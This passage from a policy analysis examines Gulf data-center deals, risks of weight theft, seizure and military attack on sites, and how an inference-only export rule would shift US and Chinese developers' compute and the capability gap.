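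So a sudden conversion would leave either government much worse off today. A host might still attempt one if AI became so valuable that it cared more about having its own frontier model than about future shipments. Just Security lists this among the circumstances in which a Gulf state might try to take control of the chips. The deterrent works only until a training run finishes, because afterwards the host can copy the weights to as many places as it likes, and no later sanction will get them back.

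A gradual change seems likelier to me than a dramatic one, or at least it fits better with how these deals have developed.

The limits on G42 have loosened in steps since 2025, each with US consent. A host country that wanted to train models could ask for an exception for one national model, then for a larger one, and US officials would have to decide each time whether refusing was worth a quarrel with an ally.

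### Theft, seizure and attack

Even if nobody trains a model at the site, serving one there creates a risk of theft, because the site holds a copy of the American company's weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB, which would fit on a portable drive or could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in 27 minutes. Capping the connection at 1 MB a second would stretch the transfer to 23 days and give the operator time to notice, but it would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

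According to Semafor, G42 says it keeps its computing equipment physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, so that an intruder cannot get in through them, and bars Chinese nationals from working in the data centers. G42 also describes staff screening, constant logging and controls modeled on US government cybersecurity standards. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* promises regular audits. These assurances come from a seller and its government, and Just Security argues that the July rule left US officials with less information and less legal authority to check them.

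Such measures are meant to stop spies and dishonest employees, and they offer less protection against the host government, which controls the land, the electricity and the police. An American operator could encrypt the weights and keep the keys in the United States, but the chips need decrypted weights to run the model. A government that seized a working data center would have both the weights and the chips to run them, so Ord's point that stolen weights are worth less without chips would not apply.

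Military attack is the danger that has materialized. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates early in the 2026 war. When Just Security published its analysis in July, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and Iranian missiles had just hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have also threatened Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI on the Abu Dhabi campus.

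Losing one large site would be serious. At 8 percent of peak speed, 35,000 GB300s could generate about 3 trillion tokens a day with the example model, or 3 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. An operator could move that work only if it had idle chips at other sites, and those cost as much as the ones in Abu Dhabi. Inference recovers more easily than training in one respect, because each surviving site can keep serving its own customers.

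### The case for building there anyway

Supporters of US-run sites reply that the alternative to a data center in the Gulf is often no data center at all. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) explains that permits and a shortage of grid connections hold back construction in the United States, while the Gulf states have plenty of energy and capital and few regulatory obstacles. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States can outbuild China only by adding capacity abroad. It estimates that a gigawatt powers about 500,000 chips, so the full Abu Dhabi campus could hold about 2.5 million.

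The advantage in speed was small even before the war. Just Security puts the average time to connect a 100-megawatt site at about 22 months in the Emirates and two years in the United States. Its contributors' model of data-center costs assumes a six-month wartime delay, 10 percent higher construction costs excluding the computers, and annual insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. On those assumptions, building in the Emirates earns less than building in the United States. A lasting peace would reverse some of this, but insurers and cloud companies will remember the strikes.

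Being close to customers is a weaker reason to build data centers in partner countries than the official announcements suggest. A round trip through optical fiber takes about 32 milliseconds when the data center is 3,200 kilometers away and about 120 milliseconds when it is 12,000 kilometers away. A model generating 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds to produce a 1,000-token answer, so most users would not notice the added delay. Location matters more for voice conversations and where laws require data to stay in the region.

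That leaves power as the main reason to build there, and it is a good reason as long as American companies have more chips than they can power at home. But building there may also weaken the pressure to fix the shortage at home. Just Security warned in 2025 that if companies can expand in the Gulf, they will push less for faster permits and more electricity in the United States. It suggested requiring the large cloud companies to keep most of their AI chips in the United States, or releasing each new batch for the Gulf only after equal progress on American sites. The Emirati promise to finance matching data centers in the United States has a similar aim, but the American sites were not short of money.

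## What an inference-only rule would do to the US lead

A developer uses its chips to serve customers, run experiments and train the models it releases. Many chips can do any of this work, so a foreign site that only runs models can affect how much training the developer does at home. The size of that effect depends on how the developer divides its compute among these uses.

### How developers divide their compute

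Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes all training. For 2024, Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) puts OpenAI's R&D compute at about $5 billion, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts its total spending on cloud compute at $6.8 billion, which implies that R&D took almost three-quarters of the total. Although R&D's share fell in 2025, the amount spent on it rose because OpenAI's cloud spending reached $16.3 billion.

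Epoch AI has comparable figures for three other developers. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Anthropic's are less certain because they come from press reports and Epoch worked out the serving cost from a reported profit margin.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving compute | Serving's share |
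|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Chinese companies spent little on serving partly because they had little business. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in those nine months, and Z.ai had $27 million in its half-year. The periods are too short to show a trend, and both companies have since released larger models.

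The evidence for 2026 is indirect. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion in the third quarter, but that total includes both serving and research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, so serving's share has probably kept growing. Better hardware offsets some of this pressure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

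Most R&D compute does not go into released models either. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For twelve-month periods ending in 2025, they estimate 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The margins of error are wide, and one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of the MiniMax training estimate.

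If final training runs still take a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, they take about 5 percent of all its compute. The same calculation gives about 18 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai. Under a rule that forbids only frontier training, nearly everything else could legally move abroad, except experiments large enough to count as frontier training.

### Serving abroad, developing at home

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips in its own country and needs 60,000 of them to serve customers, which leaves 40,000 for development. It then rents 60,000 chips abroad, promises to use them only for inference, and serves its customers from there. It can now use all 100,000 home chips for development, two and a half times as many as before. The developer has obeyed the rule, and an inspector at the foreign site would find only inference.

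In general, until the foreign chips cover all of the serving:

Development chips = home chips − (chips needed for serving − foreign chips)

If a share s of a developer's chips serves customers, moving all of that work abroad multiplies its R&D compute by 1 ÷ (1 − s). On the 2025 figures, OpenAI could double its R&D compute and Anthropic could increase its own by about two-thirds. MiniMax would gain 27 percent and Z.ai only 5 percent, because they used a smaller share of their compute to serve customers. Alibaba and ByteDance run much larger consumer services, so they would probably gain more.

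The Chinese start-ups could gain much more by moving other work abroad. Generating rollouts and synthetic data is also inference, and a rule against frontier training alone would let the start-ups run most of their experiments abroad too. If MiniMax kept only its final training runs at home, it could give those runs more than five times as much compute.

A 2.5-fold increase equals about seven months of growth in training compute at the rate Egan reports. The developer reaches a given scale about seven months earlier, but its compute grows no faster afterwards unless it keeps adding chips abroad.

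Companies already move chips between training and inference. The economist Brad DeLong describes how xAI, Meta and Google reserved GPUs to train their own models, then rented them to Anthropic for inference. Anthropic similarly divides the chips it controls between its employees and its customers. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, as saying that if employees could not use the company's models, "we could serve billions of dollars more revenue with that internal compute."

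Substitution matters most under the "total compute" view of export controls that Leicht discusses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) took that view early, arguing that the US could not expect to stop every project but could limit China's total training compute.

### When the gain is smaller

The example assumes that the developer's serving needs stay the same, that all its customers can move, and that its home chips are good at training. The table shows development capacity, in H100s, when one assumption changes at a time.

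| Situation after the developer rents 60,000 chips abroad | Development capacity at home | Compared with 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All serving moves abroad | 100,000 | 2.5 times |
| Two-thirds of the serving must stay in the country | 60,000 | 1.5 times |
| The home chips used for serving were H20s | 49,000 | 1.2 times |
| Serving needs double to 120,000 chips | 40,000 | no change |

The last row is closest to the position of American developers in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute in the third quarter under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year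 contracts. A company in that position might fill a new site in the Gulf with customers before it freed any chips in Texas.

But "no change" is relative to the original 40,000. If demand had doubled, a developer without foreign chips would have had to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers. If it would have taken them from its researchers, the site abroad protects development even though the number of research chips stays the same. The extra customers also bring in money for more chips, although this helps a Chinese company less. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

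Some customers, such as banks, hospitals and government ministries, may have to keep their data in the country. If these customers need 40,000 of the 60,000 serving chips, the foreign site can take over the work of only the other 20,000.

Chip quality weakens the effect in China more than in the United States. A developer with a mix of chips will normally train on its best ones and serve models on its weaker ones. The H20 does arithmetic at about 15 percent of the H100's speed, so 60,000 freed H20s add the training capacity of about 9,000 H100s. They would add more to reinforcement learning, where chips spend most of their time generating text and the H20's fast memory helps.

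A developer also has to control the chips it wants to reassign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models from their own clouds, and Epoch AI notes in its documentation that a developer may be unable to switch the chips that serve these sales to research. Epoch AI estimates that the sales used roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

American developers benefit from substitution in the same way as Chinese ones. OpenAI can serve customers from Abu Dhabi and use its chips in Texas for research, which is especially useful while power shortages limit construction at home. Based on the 2025 figures, it would also gain proportionally more than MiniMax or Z.ai, because serving uses a larger share of its compute and its home chips are better at training. Offering foreign inference capacity to everyone might therefore increase the US lead over these two companies, though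 perhaps not over Alibaba or ByteDance. Restricting the offer to American developers would avoid that uncertainty.

### The lead at the end of 2026

The best Chinese models have downloadable weights, so most estimates of the capability gap compare such open-weight models with closed ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

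Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Using the same firm's index, yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the gap had shrunk from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Epoch AI, which uses a broader index, doesn't find that the gap is still closing. It puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, compared with its earlier estimate of three months.

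The gap is wider in some areas. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that in cybersecurity, open-weight models, led by Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed closed ones by six to seven months. The gap may also be wider on tests whose questions developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks after the release of DeepSeek's R1, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, which would make it look closer to the frontier than it is.

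National shares of compute are harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading American developers together probably used less than half. Epoch's central estimates for those five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The US share is larger, because American companies also own much of the compute that these developers don't use. AI Frontiers estimates that the United States has nine to twelve times as much compute as China.

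If capability depended on compute alone, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of about 18 months at the growth rate that Egan reports. The measured gap is much smaller. A company behind the frontier can save compute by learning from publications and rumors which ideas work, studying the leader's models, or training on their outputs. Denain and Wu expected such a company to need fewer experiments and so to spend more of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu warn that three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

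In early 2025, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argued in The Wire China that better methods help both sides. A follower can reproduce an existing model with less compute, but a company with more chips can use the same methods to build a better one, so the leader has to keep spending to stay ahead. A tenfold difference in national compute currently goes with a measured gap of only three to seven months, which suggests that the seven months in the substitution example overstate how much closer to the frontier a developer would get.

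### What Chinese developers gain from access

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The report cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, but it fits Moonshot's earlier behavior. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) says the company was already looking for more of those chips in July to build K4, a model significantly larger than K3.

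A longer interval between releases would widen the average gap between Moonshot and the frontier, even if each new model were as competitive as the last. Suppose the frontier advances steadily and every Moonshot model is three months behind it at release. With six months between releases, the gap grows to nine months before the next model appears and averages six. With a year between releases, it grows to 15 months and averages nine. China's overall gap would widen less, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

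Moonshot's estimate is for a complete loss of overseas access, but the November rule allows small data centers and licensed ones. The estimate also doesn't separate training from inference. Under an inference-only rule, Moonshot could keep serving customers and generating rollouts abroad while it trained at home, so the delay would probably be shorter than under a complete cutoff. How much shorter depends on how Moonshot uses its foreign chips now.

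Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources said that American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. The new limits on overseas computing could now push the release into 2027. An inference-only rule would not address distillation, but if the source is right, safeguards against it slowed Z.ai before the new chip rule could have had much effect.

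Z.ai kept releasing models, however. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times that size.

The January 2026 policy on H200 sales would let Chinese companies buy much more compute. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate of nearly one million chips, which would provide more than four-fifths of the compute that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had for all purposes at the end of 2025. That is a small amount by world standards. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about twice as much compute in the TPU chips it makes with Google.

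If the United States had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and China had a ninth to a twelfth of that, adding a million H200s would roughly double China's total and cut the US advantage to about five to one. The 10 million figure is an assumption, but any total near it gives a similar result.

So far Beijing has prevented most of this. The Institute for Security and Technology cites reports that Chinese regulators approved imports selectively and sometimes made buyers also purchase a minimum amount of domestic hardware. It expected Chinese developers to rent less from American cloud providers if H200s became plentiful, and to try to buy more chips, legally or otherwise, if renting became harder. The November rule has made renting harder, so it gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to press Beijing to allow imports.

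Huawei may not fill the gap quickly. A September briefing published with The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reported that DeepSeek planned a major order of Huawei chips for a new data center but that component shortages could delay delivery.

Some of the capacity that Chinese tenants give up may go to American companies. According to The Business Times, Asian data centers have begun approaching US clients to replace them. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The drop may have other causes, but a developer such as Anthropic, which has been paying extra for short-term compute, would benefit from lower prices either way.

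### American chips, Chinese models

An inference-only rule restricts what a data center does with its chips, but not whose models it runs. An operator that wants a model nobody can withdraw has to download one. By Raschka's figures, the best model it could download is Chinese, and the best American alternative trails it by about three months.

Running Chinese models on American hardware is already an ordinary business. According to Sacra, US inference providers such as Fireworks offer Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from servers in the United States. An operator in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur could do the same with exported Nvidia chips and comply with an inference-only rule. Sacra's examples are all American, so they show that such a service is practical but not how common it is abroad.

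If a foreign site ran Kimi instead of Claude on Nvidia chips, the chip sale would still count towards Nvidia's market share, but American model developers would lose the customer. Anthropic would forgo revenue that helps fund more than its computing. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, including for research, which left 72 cents for staff, other costs and profit.

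Cheaper models may also be lowering the prices American developers can charge. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that competitors' lower prices may have been a reason, though some of those competitors are American.

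When customers choose Kimi over Claude, Moonshot does not necessarily gain what Anthropic loses. If another company runs a downloaded copy of Kimi, Moonshot may earn nothing from the service and does not automatically see how people use it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain an advantage by applying reinforcement learning directly to users' feedback, while open models take a larger share of repetitive automated tasks. Serving Claude from a Gulf data center could therefore help Anthropic improve it, if customers and local law allowed the company to use their data. An operator running Kimi in the same data center would earn money from it, but Moonshot might receive no data it could use to improve the model.

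Washington could require foreign sites to run American models as a condition of an export license. But one US order has already led Anthropic to switch off its models worldwide, so hosts would have good reason to keep an alternative ready. A more attractive approach, which the Foundation for American Innovation proposed in 2025, is to encourage US companies to produce the best open models. Hosts could then keep an American model, although Chinese developers could download it too.

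### The effect by type of customer

The table lists the effects of an inference-only rule by type of customer. "Measured" marks figures counted or estimated from data, and "inferred" marks conclusions that depend on the substitution argument or on what buyers would probably do.

| Customer | Capability gap | Share of compute | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies with sites abroad | Measured: OpenAI used about half its 2025 compute for serving. Inferred: moving that work abroad could as much as double its R&D compute and widen the lead, unless new customers absorbed the chips. | Measured: the five leading US developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Inferred: new sites raise the US share if chips count by owner, and the host's share if they count by location. | Inferred: rises for chips, and for models where the operator runs American ones. |
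| Companies in partner countries | Inferred: little direct effect, unless they generate rollouts or synthetic data for a rival developer. | Measured: US licenses in 2025 allowed G42 and Humain up to 35,000 GB300s each. Inferred: these chips add to the partner's share. | Measured: the best downloadable model is Chinese. Inferred: US chip sales rise, but US model sales may not. |
| China-headquartered companies | Measured: open-weight models trail by three to four months on general indexes and six to seven in cybersecurity. Inferred: the gap narrows, most for companies with many users or heavy use of rollouts. | Measured: the January policy would allow just under a million H200s. Inferred: if they all arrived, China's compute would roughly double. | Measured: customers based in China provided less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Inferred: chip sales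 rise only if Beijing allows them, and the chips mostly serve Chinese models. |
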